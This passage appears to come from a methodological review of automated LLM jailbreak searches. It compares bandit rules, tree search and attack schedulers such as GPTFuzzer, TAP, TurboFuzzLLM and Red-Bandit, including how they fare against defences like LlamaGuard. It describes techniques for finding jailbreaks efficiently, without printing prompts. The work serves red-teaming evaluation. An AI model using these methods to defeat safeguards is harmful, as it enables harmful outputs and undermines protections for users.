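However, the best template on average isn't the best template for gpt-oss-20b. Thompson sampling picks templates without looking at the request, so its success rate is a weighted average of the rates of the templates it picks. An average of 49% requires at least one template that succeeds about 49% of the time or more on this model. Thompson sampling therefore at most matched the best single jailbreak for gpt-oss-20b. But it found an effective template among 70, most of which fail on this model, without any earlier results, which is useful to a tester facing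 an unfamiliar target.

The comparison with brute force has a different problem, which is that the order of the requests was chosen to mislead the brute-force attacker. With the same budget, this attacker could try all 70 jailbreaks on each of 129 requests and use the most successful one from then on. Shukla and colleagues object that the order of the requests may mislead this attacker, and they searched for and found such an order for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. With that order, the brute-force attacker settled on an encoding that worked on 5.1% of the test requests, while Thompson sampling reached 67.2%.

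This shows that a bad order exists, but a tester can avoid it by shuffling the requests. With 129 requests drawn at random, the standard error of each jailbreak's success rate is at most 4.4 points. A jailbreak whose true rate is 15 points below the best would score higher than the best less than 1% of the time, and one 60 points below would almost never do so. This order was also bound to hurt the even split more, because the even split used only the first 129 requests, while Thompson sampling continued through another 8,907. The theory cited in the paper does not cover Thompson sampling's success here. Guarantees that hold for any order of rewards exist for EXP3, but Thompson sampling's guarantees assume fixed success rates.

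They give no result for the even split on a random order, which is the comparison a tester would need. By the arithmetic above, the even split would probably score within a few points of Thompson sampling. The case for a bandit is stronger with a smaller budget. With 1,000 calls, an even split gives each of the 70 jailbreaks only 14 tries, and the standard error rises to as much as 13 points.

### Weak jailbreaks, weak contextual rules and short runs

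Next, the team removed the 60 jailbreaks with the highest average success rates and ran the experiment on the remaining ten. The success rate of uniform choice fell to about 20%, but Thompson sampling, EXP3, LinUCB and randomised weighted majority still reached about 50% or more. Thompson sampling and EXP3 can do no better than the best jailbreak on each model, so a typical model must have had one among these ten that worked about half the time, even though the ten did poorly on average. A tester who drops attacks from a library because they rarely work elsewhere may therefore drop the one that works on the next target.

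The three contextual rules in the table could in principle beat any single jailbreak, but they all did worse than EXP3 and Thompson sampling, which ignore the text of the request. The contextual rules also had an advantage, because the team chose their text features by trying every combination on validation requests, in about 1,755 runs.

Shukla and colleagues say the reason is not entirely clear, but they suspect that the features and the prediction method interact. The way the rules work suggests a more specific explanation. The features describe the request after the jailbreak has altered it, and they compress the whole text into 10 to 32 numbers. When a long template surrounds a short request, those numbers probably describe the template more than the request. LinUCB keeps a separate set of weights for each jailbreak. LinearCB and SquareCB, which did worst, use one shared set for all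 70, so they can distinguish jailbreaks only through the features. The result is evidence against this set of features, but it does not show whether better ones would help.

The rules that receive one verdict at a time also need the exploration phase. When they learned from the 1,239 test requests alone, their success rates all dropped significantly. The sample-size calculation predicts this drop, because 1,239 requests allow only about 18 tries per jailbreak, too few to tell several good jailbreaks apart. Randomised weighted majority did about as well as before because it still received 70 verdicts per request. Continuing to learn during the test, after a full exploration phase, added only 6 points for LinUCB and 5 for LinearCB.

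An attacker can also explore on a model other than the target. EXP3 weights learned on the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 gave 87% on the 27-billion-parameter version, only 2 points less than weights learned on the larger model. A tester whose target has a smaller open-weight model in the same family can therefore learn priors on that model without using queries on the target.

The highest figure in the study, an average success rate of 97%, comes from allowing five different jailbreaks per request (Success@5), so it can't be compared with the single-try rates above. The average may also hide a resistant model. An average shortfall of 3 points from 100% across 15 models is 45 points in total, and the two gpt-oss models could account for all of it.

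All these rates depend on one judge, which agreed with the reference labels about 94% of the time. The same judge supplied the rewards and scored the final test, so the bandits may have learned to exploit its mistakes. A 6% error rate is too small to explain a gain of 37 points, but it makes a measured success rate of 5% or 6% hard to distinguish from zero.

### How much a library's success rates vary between targets

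The second study uses the 30 attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry*, which are more elaborate than the fixed templates above. Six of them revise their prompts in response to the target, and five more sample several candidates and keep the best. The project's researchers ran all 30 on AdvBench against ten models, with a single judge.

The ceiling on what a rule can gain over uniform choice differs greatly between targets:

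| Target | Average of 30 attacks | Best attack | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 78.8% | 100% | 21 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 94% | 65 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | 82% | 73 points |

On GPT-3.5-Turbo, every attack works at least half the time, so a tester can pick almost any of them. On GPT-OSS-120B, half the attacks never work, and two of the 30 account for nearly half of all successes. A tester who tries five attacks at random has a one-in-six chance of including the best one. Trying attacks in a good order matters most on this model, which looks safe on average.

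In theory, a tester can save calls by comparing families of attacks before individual ones, but success rates within a family are too uneven in these figures for this to be safe. *Jailbreak Foundry* groups its attacks by how they package the request. On GPT-5.1, attacks that put the request into a formal structure, such as code or a specification, average a 65% success rate, while those that scramble it and have the model reassemble it average 26%. A search that compared the two families first would drop the second, which contains the two attacks with the highest success rates cited for GPT-5.1, 94% and 90%. The other nine attacks in that family average about 11%.

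Family averages don't transfer between models either. Formal packaging averages 65% on GPT-5.1 and 2% on GPT-OSS-120B. A prior therefore needs to come from the same target, or at least a closely related model.

### Thirty attacks and five attempts

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling* tests the case where a tester has such a prior. The researchers ran the 30 attacks on 50 AdvBench behaviours to obtain past success rates, then tested four ways of ordering the attacks on the 100 behaviours of JailbreakBench, with at most five attempts per behaviour. Each attempt is a whole attack, and some attacks send many prompts, so five attempts can involve far more than five calls to the target.

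The simplest scheduler tries the attacks in descending order of past success rate. Thompson sampling starts from the same rates and updates them after each behaviour. A third scheduler uses GPT-4o to rank the attacks for each behaviour, given the past rates and descriptions of the attacks and the target. The fourth adjusts that ranking with feedback from earlier behaviours. The targets were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma-4-26B and GPT-5.2, with GPT-5.2 tested both alone and behind three defences. Each cell gives Success@1 and then Success@5, in per cent.

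| Target | Past rates only | Thompson sampling | LLM ranking | LLM ranking with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92.0 / 99.0 | 86.2 / 99.0 | 92.0 / 99.0 | 92.0 / 99.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 59.0 / 90.0 | 49.8 / 87.0 | 59.0 / 90.0 | 55.0 / 90.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.0 / 77.0 | 43.2 / 77.6 | 39.0 / 79.0 | 44.0 / 79.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with Backtranslation | 12.0 / 62.0 | 25.4 / 62.2 | 31.0 / 67.0 | 39.0 / 67.0 |
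| GPT-5.2 with SmoothLLM | 27.0 / 51.0 | 26.2 / 54.8 | 27.0 / 54.0 | 27.6 / 55.0 |
| GPT-5.2 with LlamaGuard | 3.0 / 19.0 | 5.4 / 25.4 | 5.0 / 28.0 | 14.0 / 34.6 |

On the first two targets, Thompson sampling does worse than the old ranking. Its first attempt succeeds on 86.2% of behaviours on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 49.8% on Gemma-4-26B, compared with 92.0% and 59.0% for the old ranking. The old ranking already put a strong attack first, so exploring mostly meant starting with a weaker one. On Gemma-4-26B, this added 23 attempts per 100 behaviours.

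Much of this loss comes from how little weight the scheduler gives to past results. Each past success rate was measured on 50 behaviours, but the prior counts as only seven tries. Suppose one attack succeeded on 90% of the earlier behaviours and another on 70%. With these settings, Thompson sampling draws the higher value for the weaker attack about a quarter of the time, compared with less than 1% if the prior counted as 50 tries. A tester who trusts the old rates can reduce the loss by giving them more weight, but the scheduler would then learn more slowly when those rates are wrong.

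On GPT-5.2 without a defence, the top attack in the old ranking worked on only 36 of the 100 behaviours. Feedback moved better attacks to the front and raised Success@1 to 43.2%, but Success@3 rose only from 69.0% to 69.2% and Success@5 from 77.0% to 77.6%. Within a few attempts, both orders apparently reach attacks that break about the same number of behaviours. Feedback therefore saved testers some attempts, reducing the average from 2.60 to 2.53 per behaviour, but found almost no additional weaknesses.

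The LLM ranking never does worse than the old ranking in this table, and without a defence it adds at most 3 points. On GPT-5.2, the ranking with feedback cuts the tokens used on attacks from 3,535 to 2,446 per behaviour, but producing the ranking takes 11,885 tokens. The provider serves about 90% of the ranking's input from a cache. Even if cached tokens are not counted, the remaining 1,200 or so cancel the saving of 1,089. The LLM ranking is therefore more useful to a tester who is short of attempts than to one who is short of tokens.

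### When the old ranking goes stale

The three defences show what happens to a prior when the target changes after the earlier tests. Backtranslation infers the likely request from the model's response, which can expose a disguised intent. SmoothLLM runs slightly altered copies of the prompt and combines the results, which defeats attacks that depend on exact wording. LlamaGuard is a separate classifier that checks prompts and responses for unsafe content, so an attack has to get past both the classifier and the model.

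LlamaGuard changes the old ranking the most. The attack that ranked first drops out of the top ten, and the one that ranked seventh becomes the best. With attacks ranked by past success rates alone, Success@5 falls from 77% to 19%. Success@3 is also 19%, so the fourth and fifth attacks in the old order add nothing.

The researchers measure the change with a statistic that compares how hard the behaviours are in the earlier and later tests, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. It rises from 0.08 without a defence to 0.63 with LlamaGuard. This rise doesn't establish that a ranking is stale, because the statistic would also rise if the defence weakened every attack by the same proportion, which would leave their order unchanged. The relevant evidence is how the attacks' positions in the ranking change.

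Feedback recovers only part of the loss. Thompson sampling reaches a Success@5 of 25.4%, 6.4 points more than the old ranking, but at three attempts it does slightly worse, with 17.6% against 19%. It has little to learn from, since one pass through the 100 behaviours yields only about 25 successes in about 443 attempts. Combining the LLM ranking with feedback works best, at 34.6%. About two thirds of the behaviours are still unbroken after five attempts, and this figure doesn't show how many of them the other 25 attacks would have broken.

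Against the Backtranslation defence, choosing a better first attack raises Success@1 from 12% with the old ranking to 25.4% with Thompson sampling and 31% with the LLM ranking. The instructions to GPT-4o describe the target model but not the defence, so the LLM ranking's advantage can't come from tailoring the choice of attack to Backtranslation. Part of it may come from varying the first attack between behaviours, whereas the old ranking always starts with an attack that this defence mostly stops. By the fifth attempt the differences are small again, and feedback adds 0.2 points to the old ranking and nothing to the LLM ranking.

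At five attempts, the benefit of feedback depends on how stale the prior is. Thompson sampling has the same Success@5 as the old ranking on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and is 3 points lower on Gemma-4-26B. On GPT-5.2, it is less than 1 point higher when the model is used alone or with Backtranslation, 3.8 points higher with SmoothLLM, and 6.4 points higher with LlamaGuard. Each point is one behaviour out of 100, so only the LlamaGuard difference is large enough to be of much interest, and it still needs a confidence interval.

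### Results without a prior

The researchers repeated the tests without defences after removing the past success rates. Without these rates, the old ranking becomes a random order, Thompson sampling starts with equal priors, and GPT-4o receives only the descriptions. Each cell gives Success@1, Success@3 and Success@5 as percentages.

| Target | Random order | Thompson sampling | LLM ranking | LLM ranking with feedback |
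|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15 / 72 / 83 | 78 / 93 / 96 | 47 / 93 / 96 | 47 / 93 / 97 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 18 / 62 / 74 | 47 / 76 / 80 | 34 / 70 / 82 | 50 / 76 / 82 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 / 10 / 19 | 40 / 59 / 64 | 20 / 33 / 55 | 32 / 56 / 61 |

The random baseline appears to use one fixed order of attacks for each target instead of an average over many orders. If the order were random for every behaviour, each position would succeed equally often on average, and three attempts could break at most three times as many behaviours as one. That limit would be 45% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where the reported figure is 72%, and 54% on Gemma-4-26B, where the reported figure is 62%. Chance variation over 100 behaviours can't plausibly explain the gap on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but a single order that began with a poor attack followed by a good one would.

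This matters most for GPT-5.2, where the researchers report that past success rates improve the static ranking by 49 points on average. That number compares the ranking based on past success rates with what was probably one unlucky draw of attacks. A fair baseline would average over many random orders, or calculate the expected result from the full table of outcomes. Without that, the 49 points are not a reliable estimate of how much a prior helps.

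The other columns may also come from single runs, since every entry without a prior is a whole number. The corresponding entries for Thompson sampling with a prior are averages over five orders of the behaviours, and most are not whole numbers.

The results for Thompson sampling are still informative, because they don't depend on the random baseline. With no prior, its first attempt succeeds on 78% of behaviours on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 47% on Gemma-4-26B and 40% on GPT-5.2, which is 3 to 8 points lower than with a prior. A hundred behaviours are thus enough for Thompson sampling to find a good first attack, but not to find a good set of five on GPT-5.2, where Success@5 is 64% without the prior and 77.6% with it.

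Adding the LLM ranking to the feedback does not always help. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the ranking with feedback has a Success@1 of 47%, the same as without feedback, while Thompson sampling alone reaches 78%. On GPT-5.2, Thompson sampling alone also has a higher success rate at one, three and five attempts. This happens because the scoring formula gives feedback so little weight that an attack GPT-4o wrongly ranks near the top tends to stay there.

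The same property makes the combined scheduler stable. Schedulers that learn from earlier behaviours give results that depend on the order of the behaviours, so the researchers ran each one, with its priors, on five fixed orders. The gap between the highest and lowest Success@5 was 2 to 8 points for Thompson sampling and at most 2 points for the LLM ranking with feedback. The LLM ranking is stable partly because the feedback has so little influence. For Thompson sampling, the gap is often as large as the average gain from using the scheduler. It is 8 points against an average gain of 3.8 with SmoothLLM, and 7 points against 6.4 with LlamaGuard. A tester who runs Thompson sampling on only one order could easily find a gain twice as large as the average or none at all.

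### What a frozen library cannot show

A search through a fixed library can find only the weaknesses that its attacks can exploit. The attack that works best on GPT-OSS-120B dates from February 2025, and the second best from October of that year. A library fixed at the end of 2024 would have contained neither, so even the best ordering of its attacks would have made the model look safer than it is. *Jailbreak Foundry* addresses this problem by having language-model agents turn papers into working code, which takes 28 minutes per attack on average. This shortens the delay between an attack's publication and its addition to the library, but it doesn't help with unpublished attacks.

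The priors also become less accurate when published attacks are reimplemented for a library. *Jailbreak Foundry* repeated the original experiments under matching conditions and found success rates that differed from the published ones by 5.7 points on average, and by up to 20 in single cases. A tester who takes priors from the literature should expect errors of this size even on the same target.

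Both studies also use targets that don't change during a test. Shukla and colleagues replay stored responses, and the schedulers in *Budgeted Attack Scheduling* start afresh for each combination of model and defence. A released product, however, may change during a test. In a small trial on xAI's Grok, Shukla and colleagues used EXP3 weights learned on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and succeeded 21% of the time, but the rate varied considerably with the model's settings and the time of day.

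Ordinary Thompson sampling would adapt slowly to such a change because it never discards old results. Suppose an attack has succeeded 40 times in 100 tries when the provider introduces a filter that blocks it completely. With equal priors, its estimated success rate is about 40% at that point, and it would fall below that of a rival attack at 30% only after about 35 more failures. A rule that gives more weight to recent results would switch sooner, but its estimates would be noisier when the target doesn't change. Neither frozen-library study tests that trade-off.

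## Experiments in which the search writes new prompts

At each step, a search through a fixed library chooses only which attack to try next. A search that writes its own prompts chooses an existing prompt to start from (the parent), a way to alter it, and how many calls to use to test the result. Promising new prompts join the pool and can become parents themselves, so the search has more options to choose from as its query budget runs down.

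Bandit theory fits this problem only loosely. UCB1 tries every arm once before it starts to choose among them, so it may never start choosing if each try adds another arm. An arm's value also differs here, because a parent prompt is worth picking if altered copies of it work, whether or not it works itself. These searches therefore usually credit a parent with the success of its offspring.

A new method of this kind tends to differ from older ones in several ways. It may have a better rule for picking parents, better ways of altering prompts, a stronger attacker model or a larger budget. Researchers measure what the rule contributes by running an ablation, in which they replace the rule with something simpler, such as random choice, and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

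### Which prompt to alter next

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) takes its name from fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it altered inputs until one makes it crash. The search starts with a pool of 77 templates written by people. At each step, the program picks a template from the pool, has ChatGPT alter it in one of five ways, such as shortening it or merging it with another template, and tests the result on 100 harmful questions. If the new template works on at least one question, the program adds it to the pool.

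The main experiment, on Llama-2-7B-Chat, had a budget of 50,000 calls. Each test took 100 calls, which allowed 500 new templates, or between six and seven for each of the 77 originals. This is a small number of picks for a bandit rule, but each pick provides much more information than a single 0 or 1 would, because it returns a success rate over 100 questions.

GPTFuzzer picks a parent using a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. It arranges the templates in a tree, with the original templates branching from the root and each new template below its parent. The search starts at the root and moves at each level to the child with the highest score, calculated much as in UCB1. It normally follows a branch to its end, but at each level it has a fixed chance of stopping early, so that older templates also get picked.

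After the test, every template on the path receives the reward, less a penalty that grows with the path's length. Suppose the penalty is 0.05 per node and the new template works on 30 of the 100 questions. If the path has four nodes, including the root, each receives 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. If it has two, each receives 0.20. The penalty makes the search less likely to use the whole budget on one long line of descent.

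Yu and colleagues compared this rule with three simpler ones, using the same starting templates, alterations and budget. The table also includes results for the human-written templates without any search.

| How the search picks a parent | Questions broken by the best template | Questions broken by the best five together |
|---|---|---|
| No search, human-written templates only | 20% | 47% |
| Random choice | 37% | 55% |
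| Round-robin (each template in turn) | 29% | 59% |
| UCB | 55% | 81% |
| Tree search | 60% | 87% |

Altering randomly chosen templates raises the best template from 20% to 37%, and choosing them by tree search adds another 23 points. For the best five templates, random choice adds 8 points and tree search another 32. On this target, the selection rule accounts for over half of the improvement in the best template and four fifths in the best five.

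The advantage of tree search over plain UCB is much less certain. It amounts to 5 or 6 questions out of 100, from what appears to be a single run of each rule. Other runs in the same study differed by a similar amount. The search's best template reached 47% when it started only from templates that had worked on at least one question, and 53% when it started only from templates that had failed on every question. A worse starting point would hardly help in itself, so differences of this size probably mean little. But the gap between either adaptive rule and random choice is large enough to take seriously.

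How well a selection rule works also depends on how varied the candidates are. When tree search used only one type of alteration, the best template reached between 23% and 47%, depending on the type. Limiting the search to one type therefore lowered the result about as much as removing the selection rule.

Knowing which starting templates have worked before can save many calls. Yu and colleagues took the 46 questions that none of the human-written templates had broken on Llama-2-7B-Chat and allowed 500 calls for each. Starting from all 77 templates, the search broke 43 of the questions and used 178 calls on average. Starting from the five templates with the best record on other questions, it broke all 46 and used an average of 22. However, finding those five had taken 7,700 calls, because it required trying every template on every question. If the averages cover all 46 questions, starting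 from the five saved about 7,100 calls, nearly as many as it took to find them. A later experiment could reuse them with almost no further calls.

Tree search can also run over the turns of a conversation, as in DAMON, a multi-turn jailbreak search from 2025. In such a search, each node is the conversation up to a certain turn, and the verdict on a finished conversation counts towards every turn that led to it. An opening message that gets a harmless reply can still have a high average if many conversations that begin with it succeed. Feedback is slow, though, because if a conversation has five turns and the judge rates only the last reply, each verdict takes five calls. A single verdict also can't show which turns determined the outcome.

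### How much to spend on each new prompt

GPTFuzzer uses 100 calls on every template it writes, including those that fail on the first 50 questions. Later methods save calls by dropping poor prompts sooner, in some cases before sending them.

TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues introduced in *Tree of Attacks* (2023), extends PAIR, in which an attacker model rewrites a prompt after each failure. In TAP, the attacker model writes four variants of each prompt instead of one, and an evaluator model discards those that no longer ask for the same thing as the original request. The search sends the remaining variants to the target, scores the responses from 1 to 10 and keeps the ten best prompts for the next round. It runs for at most ten rounds per behaviour.

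Mehrotra and colleagues tested the parts of this procedure on GPT-4-Turbo with 50 behaviours from AdvBench. The full method succeeded on 84% of the behaviours and averaged 22.5 calls. Without the evaluator's filter, it succeeded on 72% and averaged 55.4 calls. With the filter but only one variant per prompt, it succeeded on 48% and averaged 33.1 calls, even though they repeated this version many times to make up for the smaller number of prompts it sends.

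The filter's main benefit is that it cut calls to the target by 59%. The 12-point difference in success is only six behaviours out of 50 and could easily be due to chance. But the filter could plausibly improve success, because without it, off-topic prompts can take some or all of the ten places and push out useful ones. The filter relies on a fixed instruction to GPT-4, so it doesn't adapt to the target, and it replaces calls to the target with calls to another model.

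Branching, by contrast, adds 36 points, too large a gain to be due to chance. Some of the gain may come from having more variants, and some from choosing well among them. The ablation doesn't separate these effects because it has no version that keeps ten prompts at random instead of the ten with the highest scores. It is therefore unknown how much TAP gains from using the target's feedback to choose which prompts to keep.

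In *TURBOFUZZLLM*, Goel, Wu and colleagues (2025) at Amazon rebuilt GPTFuzzer with a new goal of finding at least one jailbreak for each of 200 HarmBench behaviours. The budget was 4,000 calls, or 20 per behaviour. Once a template works on a behaviour, the search drops that behaviour from later tests. The search can also give up on a template partway through testing it.

A full test of one template takes 200 calls, so 4,000 calls would cover only about 20 templates, or somewhat more as behaviours drop out. TurboFuzzLLM therefore abandons a template after a run of failures equal to 10% of the questions, up to a maximum of 20. The same 4,000 calls are then enough to reject as many as 200 useless templates. A template that works on 20% of the behaviours has only about a 1% chance of failing 20 times in a row, while one that works on 1% has an 82% chance. The rule sometimes discards a modestly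 useful template, since one that works on 5% of the behaviours has a 36% chance of failing its first 20 tries. The search can later retest such a template unaltered.

For the other two decisions, TurboFuzzLLM uses simple learning rules. It picks the parent with a form of epsilon-greedy, in which the non-random picks favour templates in proportion to their estimated value instead of always taking the best. It picks the alteration by Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state. Here the action m is the alteration, and the state s is the human-written template from which the parent descends. After each test the search updates the table:

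Q(s, m) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, m) + α × [r + γ × maxₐ Q(s, a)],

where r is the new template's success rate, α = 0.4 and γ = 0.1. The last result thus counts for 40% of the new estimate, and the small γ means that the term for future value has little effect. By keeping a separate row for each ancestor, the search can learn that an alteration suits the descendants of one template but not those of another.

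Goel and colleagues removed the parts of the method one at a time, with GPT-4o as the target:

| Version | Behaviours broken | Calls per broken behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98% | 20.3 |
| Random choice of alteration | 75% | 26.5 |
| GPTFuzzer's tree search for choosing the parent | 72% | 27.6 |
| Both of these changes | 76% | 26.1 |
| No new types of alteration | 54% | 37.1 |
| No warm-up with the original templates | 93% | 21.4 |
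| No early exit | 31% | 65.6 |
| No early exit and no warm-up | 42% | 47.9 |
| GPTFuzzer | 28% | 73.3 |
| GPTFuzzer with 20,000 calls | 69% | 144.0 |

The full method beats GPTFuzzer by 70 points. Without the new selection rules, it still reaches 76%, so if those rules are added last, they account for 22 points of the gain, and the new alterations, early exit and warm-up account for the other 48. No single division of the gain is correct, because the parts depend on one another and their shares change with the order in which they are added. The full method loses 22 points without the selection rules, 44 without the new alterations, and 56 without early exit and warm-up, which adds up to far more than 70.

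Early exit probably matters less than the 31% for the version without it suggests. In the warm-up, the search tries the original templates before it writes any new ones. If it starts with about as many as GPTFuzzer's 77, testing each on up to 200 behaviours would use up the 4,000 calls before the search had altered anything. This would also explain why removing the warm-up as well raises the result to 42%. A fairer comparison is between the two versions without a warm-up, which reach 93% with early exit and 42% without it. That 51-point difference is still more than twice what the selection rules contribute.

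Early exit also helps the selection rules, because using fewer queries per test gives them enough steps to learn something. The chance of picking a parent at random starts at 100% and shrinks by 3% of its current value at a time, to a minimum of 20%. If it shrinks at every step, it reaches the minimum after about 53 steps. A search limited to 20 full tests would still pick its parent at random more than half the time.

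The figures for the selection rules are harder to interpret. Changing one rule lowers the score by 23 or 26 points, but changing both lowers it by only 22. Either the two rules help only in combination, or results vary by several points from run to run. Goel and colleagues report one figure for each version, so we can't tell which. They also didn't test choosing the parent at random, so their ablation shows that the bandit did better than tree search under these conditions, but not how much better it did than chance. The bandit's advantage here need not contradict the good result for tree search in GPTFuzzer, where the budget was over ten times as large and the goal was to find the best reusable templates.

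With a larger budget of 20,000 calls, GPTFuzzer breaks 69% of the behaviours, which closes 41 points of the 70-point gap. That is still fewer than TurboFuzzLLM breaks with 4,000 calls and without the new selection rules. On easy targets such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemma 7B, both methods break every behaviour. They also need nearly the same number of calls on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 3.1 per behaviour for GPTFuzzer and 2.8 for TurboFuzzLLM.

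### Choosing among trained attackers

A search can also use a small, fixed set of arms, each of which generates a new prompt whenever the rule picks it. Red-Bandit does this with ten attack styles. For each style, Ziakas and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate add-on to the same attacker model, Mistral-7B. The training rewarded prompts that a safety classifier rated as unsafe, so it needed no calls to the target. After training, the bandit picks a style for each attempt and learns from the target's responses.

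This design makes it possible to separate the effect of choosing well from that of writing well. Ziakas and colleagues ran all four combinations on Llama-3.1-8B, with one attempt per behaviour on what appear to be the 104 AdvBench behaviours they had set aside for testing:

| | Styles picked uniformly | Styles picked by the bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 38.5% | 50.9% |
| Trained attacker | 55.8% | 58.7% |

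The bandit adds 12.4 points with an untrained attacker and 2.9 points with a trained one. The 2.9-point gain is three behaviours out of 104, which is well within chance. Training without a bandit adds 17.3 points. For a tester who can train the attacker, most of the improvement therefore comes from better prompts, and the evidence that the bandit adds anything further is weak.

The bandit may add so little after training because training made all ten styles about equally effective. Or the run may have been too short, since 104 attempts over ten styles give about ten each, enough to detect a very large gap in success rate but not one of 10 or 15 points. The success rate of each trained style would settle this, but the published figures show only how often the bandit picked each one.

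The judge in this experiment was also lenient. It counted a response as a success if the response contained no phrase from a list of common refusals, so evasive or useless answers could pass. Ziakas and colleagues used a trained classifier for their tests on HarmBench, but only the list for the ablation.

Red-Bandit's best results allow ten or twenty attempts per behaviour, and the ablation doesn't apply to those results. If uniform choice succeeds on 55.8% of single attempts, ten independent attempts would succeed more than 99.9% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because some behaviours are much harder than others, but the calculation shows that ten attempts may leave a selection rule little room to improve on uniform choice. On HarmBench, going from ten attempts to twenty raised the UCB version's success on Llama-2-7B from 65.5% to 85.0%, a bigger gain than the bandit produced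 in the ablation.

### Choosing among trillions of combinations

Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, did the opposite and gave the bandit an enormous number of options. They used 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics from WildTeaming, an earlier project that collected them online. The search combines one request with one or more tactics into an instruction, and an attacker model uses it to write a prompt. There are about 670 million possible combinations with one tactic and more than 8 trillion with two.

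There are too many combinations to score them all, so the search draws 500 at random at each step. A small neural network predicts the reward of each and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The rule works like ordinary Thompson sampling, except that each candidate has a normal distribution with the predicted mean and variance. After a success, the search blocks that exact combination, so it can use what it has learned only by finding similar ones.

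The network can recognise a resemblance because it receives a separate summary of the meaning of each part, ten numbers for the request and ten for each tactic. The contextual rules of Shukla and colleagues, which did poorly, used a single summary for the request and the jailbreak together. Separate summaries may be why the approach works here. When Zymet and colleagues used a language model whose summaries don't place texts with similar meanings close together, the bandit learned more slowly and ended with a lower success rate.

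WildTeaming combines requests and tactics at random, so it serves as the control. Zymet and colleagues ran both methods for 10,000 trials with the same attacker model and judge. They tested the bandit in two settings, a "subtle" one that explores widely and an "aggressive" one that concentrates on what has worked. Each table cell shows the success rate per attempt and, in brackets, the number of different requests for which the search succeeded at least once.

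| Target | Random choice | Subtle bandit | Aggressive bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% (2,408) | 36.3% (3,021) | 56.7% (2,613) |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% (864) | 15.5% (1,321) | 45.0% (1,052) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% (1,763) | 24.7% (2,240) | 55.8% (1,900) |

This is the cleanest and largest ablation of a selection rule in these studies. Only the way the search picks a combination changes, and with 10,000 trials the sampling uncertainty in each rate is less than one percentage point. The choice of bandit rule seems to matter little. In a separate test on Mistral-7B, the final success rate was about 78% with Thompson sampling and about 75% with a UCB rule.

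However, the bandit picks the harmful request as well as the tactic, so it can raise its success rate by picking requests that the target complies with more often. Suppose 80% of the requests succeed on 2% of attempts and the other 20% succeed on 36%. Random choice then succeeds 8.8% of the time, as it did on Llama-3-70B. A bandit that picks only from the easier 20% would reach 36% without choosing tactics any better than chance.

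In the aggressive setting, the successful requests became more alike as the run went on, and on Llama-3-70B they clustered more in medical and health topics. The tactics hardly narrowed. On Mistral-7B, 500 successful attacks still used about 480 different tactics, compared with about 500 under random choice. Zymet and colleagues infer that the targets' defences are aimed at kinds of request and not necessarily at kinds of tactic. If so, much of the bandit's gain comes from the choice of request, and a tester with a fixed list of requests would not get that part of the gain.

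The number of different requests broken supports the same conclusion. On Llama-3-70B, the aggressive bandit had about five times as many successes as random choice but broke only 22% more requests, because it broke the same ones repeatedly, about four times each. The subtle bandit had a much lower success rate but broke 53% more requests than random choice. The aggressive setting may suit testers collecting attacks for safety training, who may want several versions of an attack on the same weak spot, but the subtle setting is better for surveying a model's weaknesses.

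Training the bandit on one model also helped it on another. Zymet and colleagues trained it on Mistral-7B and then ran it on Llama-3-70B without further learning. The aggressive version succeeded on 25.4% of attempts, about halfway between random choice and a bandit trained on Llama-3-70B itself. A bandit transferred in the other direction performed almost as well as one trained on Mistral-7B, succeeding on 55.5% of attempts compared with 56.7%. The bandit itself requires negligible computation, and runs with it took about as long as runs with random choice.

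### Unequal budgets in the published comparisons

An ablation compares a method with a weakened version of itself. Most papers also compare the new method with earlier ones, and the highest success rates appear there. These comparisons are much less reliable than ablations as evidence about selection, because the methods often differed in their number of calls, their opportunities to learn, or their rules for counting a success.

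The HarmBench test of Adaptive Instruction Composition is the clearest case. The search had to work through a fixed list of 400 behaviours, so the bandit could pick only the tactic. It elicited 100% of the behaviours from Mistral-7B and 93.4% from Llama-3-70B. The next best method, AutoDAN-Turbo, reached 97.6% and 67.2%, and TAP reached 62.5% and 24.4%. But the bandit had first trained for 10,000 trials on each target, then got up to 150 attempts at each behaviour. The training alone comes to 25 calls per behaviour, as many as TAP typically used for a whole search in the tests by Mehrotra and colleagues.

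Zymet and colleagues took the figures for competing methods from the paper that introduced AutoDAN-Turbo. They also used that paper's limit of 150 attempts, so their comparison with AutoDAN-Turbo is more closely matched than the others. One strength is that they used different judges to train the bandit and to score the test.

The test has no control with random tactics, which is essential when each behaviour gets 150 attempts. If each attempt has only a 1.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 150 is 93%. Random choice succeeded on 8.8% of attempts on Llama-3-70B in the earlier experiment, although with other requests and another judge, so random tactics might also have come close to 93.4% here. The result shows that the whole system is effective with this many attempts, but not whether the bandit contributed.

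Red-Bandit's comparison on AdvBench gives every method the same number of attempts. On the closed models, however, Red-Bandit could learn from each of the target's responses, while its rivals reused prompts optimised on a different model. Ziakas and colleagues took the rivals' figures from an earlier paper. On GPT-4o, Red-Bandit's UCB version succeeded on 93.3% of behaviours within ten attempts, compared with 82.4% for the best rival, Atoxia. With a single attempt it was behind, at 29.8% against 48.2%. The advantage at ten attempts may come from the bandit or from having ten styles to draw on. A ten-attempt run with styles chosen uniformly at random would have distinguished between these explanations.

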